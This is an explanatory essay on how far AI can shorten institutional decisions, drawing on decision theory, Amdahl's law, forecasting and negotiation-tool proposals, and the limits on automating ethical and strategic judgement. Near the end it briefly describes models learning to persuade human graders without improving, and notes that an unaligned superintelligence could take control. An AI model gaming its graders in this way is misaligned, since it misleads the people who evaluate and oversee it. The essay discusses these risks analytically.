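# Can AI speed up human decisions and institutions, and what limits remain on automating judgement?

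## What a decision consists of, and which parts a machine can shorten

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can search thousands of documents, estimate the probability of an event, draft a policy paper and write the case against it, often in less time than a person needs to read the result. Faster analysis does not necessarily lead governments, companies and AI developers to decide sooner or better. An institution still has to judge how much it values each possible outcome, consult the people it is required to consult and get approval from someone with the authority to give it. Researchers disagree about how much of this process AI can shorten and how much of it AI should do.

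### The stages of a decision

Herbert Simon, who founded much of the study of decisions in organisations, divided a decision into four phases: intelligence, design, choice and review (Pomerol and Adam, 2008, *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*). "Intelligence" here means roughly noticing that something calls for a decision and finding out about it. Dividing a decision into eight stages instead makes it easier to see where AI can be used.

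When a regulator receives scattered reports of bee colonies dying near fields treated with a certain pesticide, it first has to recognise that they raise a question it should address. It gathers evidence, such as residue tests and colony counts. It predicts how a restriction would affect bees and harvests, and drafts options, such as a full ban or a ban on spraying during flowering. It then values the outcomes, judging how much lost farm income a saved colony justifies and whether small growers should bear the loss. Someone authorises one of the options. Inspectors and farmers carry it out, and a few seasons later the regulator reviews what happened.

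Authorising is a separate stage because the people who work out what to do are often not the people who can commit the institution to doing it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, builds a theory on this separation, in which many analysts and AI systems can help form a judgement but only a few roles have permission to act on it. Caveats can get lost between the two stages. In Hill's example, an analyst finds with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summarising, the executive reads that the analysis has identified option A as optimal. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Hill has not measured how often it happens, and it happened before AI, but a tool that produces summaries quickly can save drafting time while leaving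 the person who signs less informed. Hill also allows that authority can be given in advance. An executive who approves the rules for an automated process in effect authorises thousands of later decisions at once, so none of them has to wait for a signature.

The list of stages is a contested simplification. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) criticised research on organisations for continuing to treat decisions as identifiable outcomes of processes that can be isolated from everything else going on. The order can also change, as when the regulator learns during its consultation that a ban would push farmers towards a worse chemical, and goes back to gathering evidence. The stages are still useful for asking what kind of work a machine is doing, as long as nobody treats them as a fixed sequence.

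### Prediction and judgement

These stages involve two kinds of thinking, prediction and judgement. Prediction is estimating what is true or what will happen, including what an action would bring about. Judgement is deciding what outcomes are worth, which standard applies, or what to do when the evidence does not settle the matter. This distinction draws heavily on *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), who use "judgement" more narrowly to mean working out what each action would be worth in each situation. They argue that recent advances in AI are advances in prediction, and they examine how cheaper prediction affects the value of judgement.

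Their everyday case is a bank that sees a credit card transaction and must approve or refuse it. Were the bank certain that the transaction was honest, it would approve; were it certain of fraud, it would refuse. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad each kind of error would be. Call the probability that the transaction is honest μ. Refusing is the safe action, with a payoff of S whatever the truth. Approving is the risky one, which pays R if the transaction is honest and r if it is fraudulent. The bank should approve if

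μR + (1 − μ)r > S.

Suppose the bank is 90 per cent sure that the transaction is honest, an honest sale earns it 10, and refusing earns it nothing. If a fraud costs 50, approving is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the bank should approve. If a fraud costs 100, approving is worth −1, so the bank should refuse, even though the forecast is the same. With a better forecast, the bank can sometimes decide without knowing which cost is right. It should approve when the probability that the transaction is honest exceeds about 83 per cent at the lower cost, or about 91 per cent at the higher one, so the choice of cost affects the decision only when the forecast falls between those two figures.

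In the full model, the decision-maker starts out knowing neither which of two possible states the world is in nor what the risky action would pay in each. Before any judgement, the probability that it would pay R in a given state is v, and otherwise it would pay r. The decision-maker learns the state through prediction and the payoff in that state through judgement. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the safe action is the default, so vR + (1 − v)r is no greater than S. They also assume that if the risky action would pay R in one state and r in the other, knowing this without knowing the state would not justify taking it.

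As an invented example that fits those assumptions, let S be 5, R be 10, r be −20 and v be one half, with the two states about equally likely. With perfect prediction but no judgement, the decision-maker knows which state holds but not what to do in it, so takes the safe action and gets 5, the same as with neither. With judgement but no prediction, and ignoring the time and effort judgement takes, the decision-maker takes the risky action only if it turns out to be better in both states. That happens a quarter of the time, so the expected payoff is v²R + (1 − v²)S = 6.25. With both prediction and judgement, it is vR + (1 − v)S = 7.5.

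But judgement takes time. In the model, a person thinking about a state has a chance λ of working out its payoff in each period, and every period of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by a discount factor δ, which is below 1. The 7.5 is therefore multiplied by λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ). With δ at 0.9, thinking is worthwhile only if λ is at least one sixth, meaning it takes six periods or fewer on average. Slower decision-makers do better to skip the thinking and take the safe action at once, so even a perfect forecast is of no use to them.

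Over much of the model's range, prediction and judgement are complements. Prediction saves people from thinking about situations that will not arise, and the more situations a machine can recognise, the more valuable it is to have someone who knows what to do in them. The exception is when people judge so quickly that they would have thought through both states anyway, so a forecast saves them less thinking.

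Some judgements can be made in advance. A self-driving car works because people knew beforehand what it should do in most situations, and engineers could write that down. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle common situations, where the best action is known, and situations nobody can predict, where a fixed default does as well as anything. People would handle the cases in between. Even there, they add, observing how people judge may make it possible to program machines to handle more of those cases.

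The economists' model assumes, in a footnote, that only humans can exercise judgement. The reason given in the text is that no AI could yet infer a person's values, beyond some rudimentary experiments. The economists first presented the chapter at a conference in 2017, when the AI systems in question labelled images and flagged fraud. Anyone can now ask a language model how much goodwill a bank loses by wrongly refusing a card and get a considered answer, which is why some people now deny that judgement is scarce at all. The economists' model cannot settle that dispute, because its conclusions depend on the assumption that judgement is slow and human.

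Valuing outcomes also includes work that looks more like search, such as identifying one's objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to write down their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. Across three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of. A system that proposes objectives could plausibly speed up this part of valuing while leaving the person to decide how much each objective matters. So a machine may be able to shorten only part of a stage.

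### Four meanings of "faster"

Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator's pesticide decision takes 100 days: 40 for evidence and drafting, 20 for deliberation (weighing reasons before the choice, alone or in a group), 30 for a consultation that the law requires, and 10 for sign-off. It also takes 400 hours of staff time, including 300 for evidence and drafting. Now suppose an AI system makes evidence and drafting ten times faster.

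Elapsed time, from the opening of the question to a decision in force, falls from 100 calendar days to 64. Staff hours fall much further, from 400 to 130, because the system has removed work, while consultation and sign-off are mostly waiting. If the regulator was limited by staff, it can now take on about three times as many decisions a month, provided the board that deliberates has room on its agenda. A farmer waiting for one particular ruling would still wait 64 days.

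The remaining meaning is reaching the same quality sooner. This is the hardest to establish because doing worse work also saves time, so somebody has to measure the quality. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) fixed the time and measured how quality varied. It gave 148 three-person teams a product-design task with 15 minutes for searching, 15 for selecting and 10 for review, and varied whether and when each team could use the same language model. Teams with early access produced work that scored 0.36 points higher than that of teams with late access, a moderate to large difference relative to the spread of scores, and 0.49 points higher than that of teams without AI. Late access for just as long brought no detectable gain, and continuous access did no better than early access alone. The early teams might have matched the others' quality in less than 40 minutes, but the design could not test that.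 The results do suggest that, at least for short creative tasks, the benefit an institution gets from AI depends on the stage at which it uses it.

### How much the whole gains from a faster part

The drop from 100 days to 64 is an instance of an old problem in computer engineering. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the idea that the way forward lay in computers with many processors working side by side. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed in production runs, he observed, were data-management housekeeping. That share had barely moved in ten years, and the housekeeping seemed to have to run in sequence, so that extra processors would not help with it. He concluded that effort spent on the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much. His paper contained no equation, but engineers now write the argument as

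speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time taken up by the part that improves, and s is the number of times faster that part becomes. For the regulator p is 0.4 and s is 10, which gives 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. If evidence and drafting became instantaneous, the decision would still take 60 days, a speed-up of 1.67. The first tenfold improvement saves 36 days and every improvement after that, however large, can save only four more between them. By then the bottleneck, meaning the stage that limits how fast the whole can go, lies elsewhere. Cutting deliberation from 20 days to 10 would do more than any further progress in drafting.

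The bound holds only if the process stays the same, and institutions can change their processes, sometimes without AI. If the regulator consulted the public on the question at the start, rather than on a finished draft, the 30 days of consultation could run alongside the 40 days of evidence and drafting, for a total of 70 days. This change alone would achieve most of the saving from the tenfold acceleration. Adding the AI system would then reduce the total only to 60 days, because the consultation would still be running long after the draft was ready.

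The amount of work can change too. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, pointed out that people who get a more powerful computer usually run a bigger problem in the same time rather than the same problem faster. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors by letting the parallel part of the problem grow with the machine. The serial share was 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, for which Amdahl's formula would have allowed speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. The regulator could also keep its 100-day schedule and spend 40 of those days on evidence and drafting with a tool ten times faster. It would then do 4.6 times as much work in all (0.6 + 0.4 × 10) as under the old process. It would test more options and read more studies, but the decision would still take 100 days.

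Deliberation probably takes longer as the problem grows, which weakens the analogy with computers. Gustafson could assume that the serial parts of his programs, such as loading, stayed about the same size. A board with ten times as many options will want more than 20 days to weigh them, and if the extra reading, checking and argument take 36 days, the regulator's decision will again take 100 days.

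Views differ on whether AI can shorten the 60 days that faster drafting leaves untouched. One view is that AI can speed up deliberation as well as the research around it, and can help institutions redesign consultation and sign-off. Another is that ethical judgement (what is right, fair or valuable) and strategic judgement (which course to take when other parties react, feedback is slow and the case is rarely repeated) stay with people, so AI saves little time beyond gathering evidence and drafting. The most radical view is that people should hand judgement over to AI systems once those systems judge better than they do, which would make much of the 60 days unnecessary.

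## The case that AI speeds up deliberation and institutions

People who expect AI to speed up whole decisions, and not only the research behind them, start from the pace of events. Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025), written for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that advanced AI will compress a century of progress into a decade. People would then have months to make decisions that once took years. If events ran ten times faster, the pesticide regulator would need to finish its 100-day process in 10 days to keep up, but the process would still take 60 days even if gathering evidence and drafting were instant. The optimistic view therefore depends on AI also shortening deliberation and the time it takes to reach agreement with other parties.

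Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make the fullest case for this view in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They argue that AI progress shortens the time for decisions but also makes it easier to do the thinking they require. AI tools can help people foresee new challenges and coordinate a response, which would help them handle those challenges better. Getting such tools even slightly earlier could determine whether a safeguard arrives before the danger it guards against. 80,000 Hours drew extensively on this article, so its agreement is not independent support.

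### Cheap thinking

Forethought expects a world of "abundant cognition", in which work that was once too laborious to attempt becomes practical. An AI system could check every new piece of information against an organisation's knowledge base and flag where it might call for a change of strategy. Today, if a new residue study reached the pesticide regulator on day 50, somebody would have to remember which paragraphs of the draft relied on the old figures. An AI system could also work through many possible agreements and estimate how different coalitions would react to each.

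This premise is hard to dispute, since the same models create the pressure and supply the help, but the help may not reach everyone at the same time. An AI developer can use a new model as soon as it finishes training, while a ministry under the same pressure has to wait for the release, buy access and clear the system for confidential material before the model can help.

### Why decisions go wrong

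80,000 Hours thinks most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, fail to foresee the consequences or miss a solution that would have left everyone better off. Its examples are institutions that ignored climate scientists for decades, poor responses to early COVID-19 warnings, and wars that all sides later regretted.

War fits the premise best. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that leaders often fight when a settlement would have left both sides better off, because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to each, so both do better under any division that gives each of them more than 40. Now suppose each state believes its own chance of winning is 70 per cent.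 Each will hold out for at least 60, and no division of 100 gives them both that much. A forecast that both trusted could bring their estimates closer to even odds and make a deal possible again. It would not help if one state expected the other to sign and then rearm, which is a problem that verification would have to solve.

Climate change fits less well. Scientists had supplied the facts and forecasts, and many who ignored them stood to lose money by acting. One could still call this a coordination failure, but if that term covers every case in which one party's gain is another's loss, very few failures are left to attribute to bad aims.

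The premise also supports a reply to the objection that better tools help people with harmful aims too. 80,000 Hours guesses that malicious actors are probably uncommon, so tools that help people understand the world and coordinate should do more good than harm. One case against this view is the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led unofficially in early 2025 and which was supposed to make government cheaper, partly through AI. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI In Government*, reported that it had saved little money, and blamed the aims of the people in charge rather than the technology. They thought a different administration could have used the same technology to speed up decisions on disability benefits.

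Autocrats could gain more from AI than most. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* notes that dictators usually choose officials for loyalty over talent, because able subordinates are best placed to stage a coup. AI could let them watch capable officials more closely, or do without them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from over 150 government databases and identified 8,700 officials as embezzling or favouring relatives. Local governments started rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The public gains when such a system catches embezzlers, but a ruler could also use it to find officials who are deliberately slow to carry out an unjust order.

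Forethought also warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. 80,000 Hours proposes making the tools widely available and equipping key institutions to use them, so that no single group gets a dangerous advantage. This would help, though people with equal access to the software may not get equally good results from it. In its part on tools for strategic awareness, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) acknowledges that the richest actors could outmanoeuvre the rest if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing.

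### Help inside one organisation

The simplest tools help a single organisation find facts and options it would otherwise miss. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes four ways language models ease the limits on managers' attention. They can sort incoming cases so that managers look at the ones that matter (triage), propose options that would otherwise take an extensive search to find, and summarise long material. Managers can also question a model repeatedly about trade-offs and what would happen if an assumption failed, which Park calls interactive stress-testing.

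Stress-testing applies most directly to the 20 days the regulator's board spends deliberating. A board member may wonder whether a ban still makes sense if growers switch to a worse chemical. Today she might send the question to staff and wait for the next meeting. With a language model, she could get a first answer in minutes and ask about its weak points before the discussion moved on.

But Park argues that a model can move only so far from its starting position. Vendors train their models towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment training, and customers can change their own prompts but cannot undo that training. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that remains within reach. Suppose that, under neutral wording, a model recommends option B with probability p₀. In Park's formal account, the customer can shift that probability only within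 a budget κ, which depends mainly on the vendor's training and which limits a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To get the model to recommend option A more often than B, the customer needs κ to be at least

½ ln(½ / p₀) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − p₀)).

This comes to about 0.51 when p₀ is 0.9 and about 1.61 when it is 0.99, so a firmer starting position takes much more to reverse.

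Outsiders cannot observe κ, so Park tested for its effects. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two options. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the choice is to keep producing and monitor the levels (option A) or halt production and find the source (option B). Each model answered each dilemma 50 times under neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures, which were shareholder returns, a financial crisis and competition. For the dilemmas where a model favoured B under neutral wording, Park counted how often each pressure produced a majority for A. A small version of Meta's Llama switched in 20 of 30 cases before alignment training and in 5 of 57 after it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in 15 of 60 cases, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60.

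These figures are weaker evidence of rigidity than they look. Many careful advisers would also halt production, and a shortage of money does not make the food any safer. The untrained Llama's choices changed easily because they were close to evenly split, with B chosen only 58 per cent of the time on average in the dilemmas that counted. With 50 answers per condition, a share near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so some of its reversals may be due to chance. Park measured the models' recommendations, but a board testing its own plan mainly needs good arguments against it, which a model might supply while still recommending B.

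In a second experiment, which is more worrying for the regulator, Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups by priority in general business decisions. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers first 8 per cent. Afterwards, it put shareholders first 28 per cent of the time and customers first 42 per cent. Some people will prefer the second ranking, but a model that drafts options for the regulator could likewise weight growers against beekeepers in a way nobody on the board had chosen.

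### Forecasts and scenarios on request

Forethought proposes a forecasting tool that people could query as they now query a search engine. Suppose an official asks whether restricting the pesticide would help bees. The tool would first turn this into questions with checkable answers, such as whether winter colony losses will fall below 15 per cent in the second year of a restriction. For each one, a system trained for forecasting would look up how similar cases turned out, search for what makes this case different and produce a probability. The tool would then explain the result in terms of the original question and warn the official where the forecasts don't fully answer it, since colonies can survive the winter and still be in poor health.

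As with the bank's card transactions, a confident forecast could let the board avoid an argument about values. Two members who disagree about how much farm income a colony is worth may still vote the same way if the restriction is almost certain to work or almost certain to fail.

Forecasting systems also have a clear way to improve, because events eventually show which forecasts were right, and developers can train on the scores. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters but says their calibration is inconsistent, so events they call 70 per cent likely do not reliably happen 70 per cent of the time. Past cases are also least helpful for some of the most important questions. Trusting these systems too much could make people's decisions worse.

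Scenario planning examines what might happen and what would cause it. Organisations usually do it in workshops, which are slow and expensive. In Forethought's automated version, the user describes a situation and a possible action, and the system identifies the main actors and forces. It then simulates events step by step, with language models choosing what each actor does and a "game master" model determining the effects. After hundreds of runs, it reports which outcomes were common and where a small change led to a different outcome. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and a bias in the game master would affect every run. Forethought suggests testing the method on past events, using models whose training data end before those events.

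A commenter with experience of scenario planning raised a different problem in reply to Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*. The commenter wrote that the main value often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to spend time thinking about the future. If a machine did this for them, decision-makers might lose the skill of imagining other futures and feel less close to future generations. They might also see fewer options, because the people who knew the context had not taken part. The commenter did not think these problems ruled out the idea. The objection rests on experience rather than measurement, but Forethought also describes scenario planning as a way of stretching people's thinking, which is hard to do if they don't take part. A system could prepare the scenarios and leave the board to argue through them, which would save staff weeks of preparation but take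 as much of the board's time as before.

### Reaching and keeping agreements

Forethought argues that negotiators often miss the best available deal, especially when time is short, many parties are involved or they cannot share information openly. Suppose growers and beekeepers are bargaining over spraying rights in spring and autumn. Each side divides 100 points between the seasons according to importance. Growers give 80 to autumn and 20 to spring, and beekeepers do the reverse. If they split each season equally, each side gets 50 points. If growers get their way in autumn and beekeepers in spring, each side gets 80. People can find that trade without help, but ten issues with four options each produce 4¹⁰ possible packages, more than a million, which is too many for anyone to discuss them all.

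Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026), in the series overview *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, imagine AI systems that find complicated bargains in minutes. Each side would brief an AI delegate, which would ask about anything unclear and then give the side's priorities and confidential limits to a neutral mediating system. That system would search for packages that suit everyone and propose one, and each delegate would explain to its side what that side would gain and give up. People would then accept the proposal or tell their delegate what it had misunderstood. Much of the time saved would come from removing the days or weeks between offers.

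A party may still do better by exaggerating its needs to the mediator. Economists have proved that when neither side knows the other's limits, no procedure, even one run by faster software, can in general both remove this temptation and secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

The parties also have to trust the mediator with their secrets. *LLMs as trusted mediators* considers AI developers that want to coordinate on safety measures but will not reveal how advanced their models are or what terms they would settle for. Each would send an encrypted submission to a language model running on hardware that can prove which program it is executing. That proof would assure the developers that nobody had swapped the program, but not that the language model weighs their interests fairly or that a cleverly worded submission could not sway it.

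Another approach is to compute on data that stay encrypted throughout, but *Programme thesis scaling trust*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls this "not practical yet for many applications". In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes early research, funded by the agency, on whether AI agents that do not trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own rules of interaction.

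Treaty verification helps when all parties would accept the terms if they could be sure the others would comply. Suppose two governments agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model. They settle the exact questions an AI inspector will answer, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit. Each then gives the inspector access, inside a sealed computer system, to data-centre logs and electricity records. The inspector compares these records, requests whatever seems to be missing, and reports only its answers and how complete its access was. The operators then delete the data. A human inspector cannot forget what she has seen, so governments that would refuse her access might accept an AI system they could trust not to leak.

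The inspector would have to be very accurate. If one party in twenty cheated, and the inspector caught 90 per cent of cheats but also accused 5 per cent of honest parties, about half of its accusations would be false. People would have to investigate every one. A cheating government could also feed the inspector false records. Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems might even enforce parts of a treaty, but it also sees a danger in tools that make commitments binding. Someone could use them to make threats credible and extort concessions, or humanity could lock in a choice before it was wise enough to choose well. A slow negotiation at least gives people time to notice a mistake before they make an agreement that is hard to undo.

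### What a few months could change

Forethought accepts that companies will build many of these tools anyway for profit, and doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. The speedup may be a few weeks or months for the most profitable tools, but could be many months or even years for those with less commercial appeal. 80,000 Hours, for instance, expects firms to build forecasting tools for financial trading, but sees much less commercial incentive to build sophisticated tools for reasoning about ethics. It also points out that a useful technology can exist for a long time before anyone applies it. The mRNA technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines was proven in the mid-2000s, and the vaccines arrived in late 2020.

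Speeding up safeguards by a few months might matter. Suppose that in 24 months AI systems will be able to help people design dangerous pathogens, and that a screening system that stops anyone ordering the necessary DNA will be ready in 26. Finishing the screening system three months sooner would put it in place before the danger arrives. If it were due a year after the danger arrived, the same speedup would shorten the dangerous period from twelve months to nine. Nobody knows the real dates, so the argument gives a reason to try rather than an estimate of the benefit.

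When institutions start using a tool also matters. Finishing a tool three months earlier gains nothing if institutions can't adopt it until next year's budget. Forethought notes that somebody inside an organisation usually has to stake their reputation on a new tool before the organisation will adopt it. It therefore recommends work on user interfaces, trusted brands and the readiness of key institutions, as well as on the data that developers need to train the systems.

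Work on these tools could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. 80,000 Hours worries that better forecasting could make AI systems better at planning, and that success with such tools could draw more investment into AI generally. It replies that the effect would be tiny compared with the billions that companies already spend, and that developers can favour safer tools such as fact-checkers. Work too small to speed up AI as a whole could still speed up a safeguard, because a few million dollars makes no difference to the whole field but could be the entire budget of a neglected tool. The reply is less convincing for forecasting, where improving the tool may also improve the capability that 80,000 Hours worries about.

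Forethought thinks perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should make this work a focus now, whereas 80,000 Hours would like to see a few hundred people in the field, because it expects some projects to achieve little and others to do harm.

### Better decisions or better justifications

Governments have begun using AI for routine administration. ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, an interview with Estonia's former government chief information officer Luukas Ilves, covers a chatbot on Ukraine's digital-services platform Diia, AI procurement tools in Estonia, and civil servants in Singapore who build software with AI. Ilves hopes that governments will eventually issue building permits in minutes. Permit offices apply existing rules, so most of the judgement is made before anyone submits an application. But the public also has AI, which can increase the number of requests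 governments receive. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, had filed one freedom of information request in seven years, then filed five in two weeks. An office that answers requests twice as fast will still fall behind if it receives five times as many.

In "AGI's Bureaucratic Future", published in the magazine *Pax Machina* in 2026, the legal scholar Nick Caputo argued that bureaucracy is likely to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and may expand. He sees bureaucracy as how a large society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers. He argues that AI could improve each of these functions and make an agency's reasoning easier for outsiders to examine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* also treats bureaucracies as information systems, and stresses that all such systems work by simplifying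 reality. If so, an agency with better tools would still have to choose what to leave out.

Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, objects that Caputo describes how agencies produce decisions but ignores what officials want from them. His main example is how US federal agencies make rules. An agency publishes a proposal, invites written comments and considers them before issuing the final rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant comment. The procedure sometimes works well. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, surveyed 52 agency offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes.

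Broughel thinks this worked partly because a good comment was hard to write, so the effort showed that the sender had something at stake and probably knew something about the subject. Suppose 100 informed and 100 uninformed people want to comment, and all of the informed but only ten of the uninformed can write something that sounds expert. About 91 per cent of the expert-sounding comments then come from informed people. If AI lets everyone write that way, the share falls to 50 per cent, and if the ease of writing also brings in another 900 uninformed commenters, it falls to about 9 per cent. Agencies may then discount comments in general, and informed people will have less reason to write them. Worthless comments arrived in large numbers even before generative AI made plausible text easy to produce. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to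 repeal net neutrality, and New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fabricated.

An agency could use AI to check the claims in a comment instead of relying on how expert it sounds. That would work for a residue figure that anyone can compare with published tests. It would work less well for a grower's account of conditions on her own farm, which is the kind of local knowledge a consultation is partly meant to gather.

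Broughel's deeper objection is that the reasoning an agency publishes may not be the reasoning it used. If officials have already settled on a rule for other reasons, AI will help them write a more impressive defence of it. In a note accompanying the essay, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AGI could help create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to scrutinise agencies' decisions directly.

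AI can help with oversight when the evidence is on file but nobody has had time to read it. An overseer could use AI to compare a rule with every study in the public record and find any that the agency misdescribed. But reading the file faster will not reveal a decision that officials made in an unrecorded meeting. If they left emails or notes, overseers would need the legal power to demand them before AI could help.

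## The case that ethical and strategic judgement stays with people

Many people who accept that AI speeds up research and drafting still expect people to make the hardest judgements. Some think technology will change faster than anyone can deliberate about it. Others doubt that developers can train an AI system to judge well on questions where it rarely becomes clear who was right. The oldest argument is that judgement differs in kind from calculation, so faster calculation will never supply it. That limit would be permanent, unlike a gap in training, which could close within a few years.

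### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of Forethought illustrate the worry about pace by imagining that the scientific, technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 all happened in the decade after 1925. In this scenario, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. The Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in 1962, lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

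The authors think something like this is likely. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that, if the trends of early 2025 continue, AI research effort could be growing 25-fold a year by the time it matches the human total. Computing power for running models was rising about 2.5-fold a year, and more efficient models let the same hardware do about ten times as much each year. At those rates, AI would add 24 times the human total in the following year. The authors expect fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less than mathematics.

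The 31-hour crisis overstates the problem, because in that version the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also thinks ten times as fast. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, if everything accelerated equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. Their more careful version keeps technology on its real timetable and has everyone awake for 100 minutes a day. Kennedy would then have had about 22 waking hours during those 13 days, but so would Khrushchev and the crews installing the missiles. The worry about speed is therefore strongest where machines set the pace, as in an automated cyberattack, and weaker where the opponent is another government whose leaders also need time to meet.

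The paper argues that good decisions will remain limited by the speed of human brains and by institutional schedules. That is in tension with its hopes for AI forecasters that beat the best people, AI diplomats that broker deals between rivals, and AI systems that may outperform people at ethics and large-scale strategy. If even some of those hopes come true, institutions will speed up.

The weaker claim that institutions will speed up less than technology still holds, and it is enough for the argument. The size of the gap depends on stages that faster drafting doesn't shorten, such as the pesticide regulator's 60 days of deliberation, consultation and sign-off.

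Some of those 60 days are due only to convention, since a board that meets monthly could meet tomorrow. Slow communications also caused part of the delay in 1962. A crucial letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Washington, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. But Kennedy's advisers spent much of the first week arguing, and several who had favoured an air strike came to support a naval blockade. A faster briefing might have led them to raise the objections sooner, but they would still have needed time to take them seriously. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion depends heavily on how far AI could shorten that kind of time, which they do not measure.

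### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

If people are too slow, they could leave the difficult questions to later, more capable AI. On this view, only alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims people intend, needs work now. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would solve the other problems if it were aligned, and would take control and make them irrelevant if it were not. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. For example, AI may soon search for new drugs far faster than people working by hand.

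They reject it for challenges that arrive before the AI that could handle them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. That group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

Other decisions have to start early because they take years to carry out. Political terms usually last for years, so an election held before the fastest period of change may determine who governs during it. Treaties can also take years to negotiate, and the authors doubt that superintelligence would necessarily shorten this much. Treaties can then last for decades. The last significant one on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, so rules governments write now could still bind them when companies begin mining asteroids.

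Some agreements between rivals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each think they might reach superintelligence first. Either might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. The expected share is the same, but if a fifth would make a country immensely rich, having everything would not be worth five times as much. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Even a very wise AI adviser could not recreate the earlier uncertainty if it arrived after the race.

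The time it takes to make treaties is the weakest of these reasons, because Forethought elsewhere expects AI to shorten negotiations. The argument from uncertainty does not depend on speed, but it requires a commitment that would still bind a country once it was powerful enough to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard, and suggest that AI could help. All of these reasons concern timing, so they show that people will have to make some decisions before better AI exists, but not that people would make those decisions better than that AI would.

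### Learning to judge without feedback

The writer and computer engineer Wei Dai is more concerned with whether AI systems will learn to judge well. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), he expects AI systems by default to be too poor at philosophical reasoning to guide people safely through the development of advanced AI, even if their goal is to help.

His reason is that models learn from rewards. Developers can reward a model for writing software that passes its tests or for making forecasts that turn out right. But no event will show whether a model was right about how much the living owe to future generations, so the reward has to come from human graders, who disagree with one another and may prefer answers that sound like their own opinions. A model trained on their ratings could become very good at persuading graders without becoming better at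 ethics.

High-level strategy has much the same problem. Suppose an adviser's strategies succeed 60 per cent of the time, and an average adviser's succeed half the time. An observer would need to watch about 200 comparable decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of telling this skill from luck by the usual statistical standard. A chess program can play that many games in an afternoon, but a government may negotiate only one treaty on advanced AI in a generation, and it will never find out how the treaty it rejected would have worked.

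Wei Dai still thinks strategy may be significantly easier to teach than philosophy. People have a clearer idea of what they are aiming for in strategy, since they can often agree on whether a plan achieved its goal even when they dispute the goal, while in philosophy they also disagree about what would count as an answer. High-level strategy is also continuous with smaller tasks that are easier to train, such as winning a game or planning a campaign, so some of the skill may carry over.

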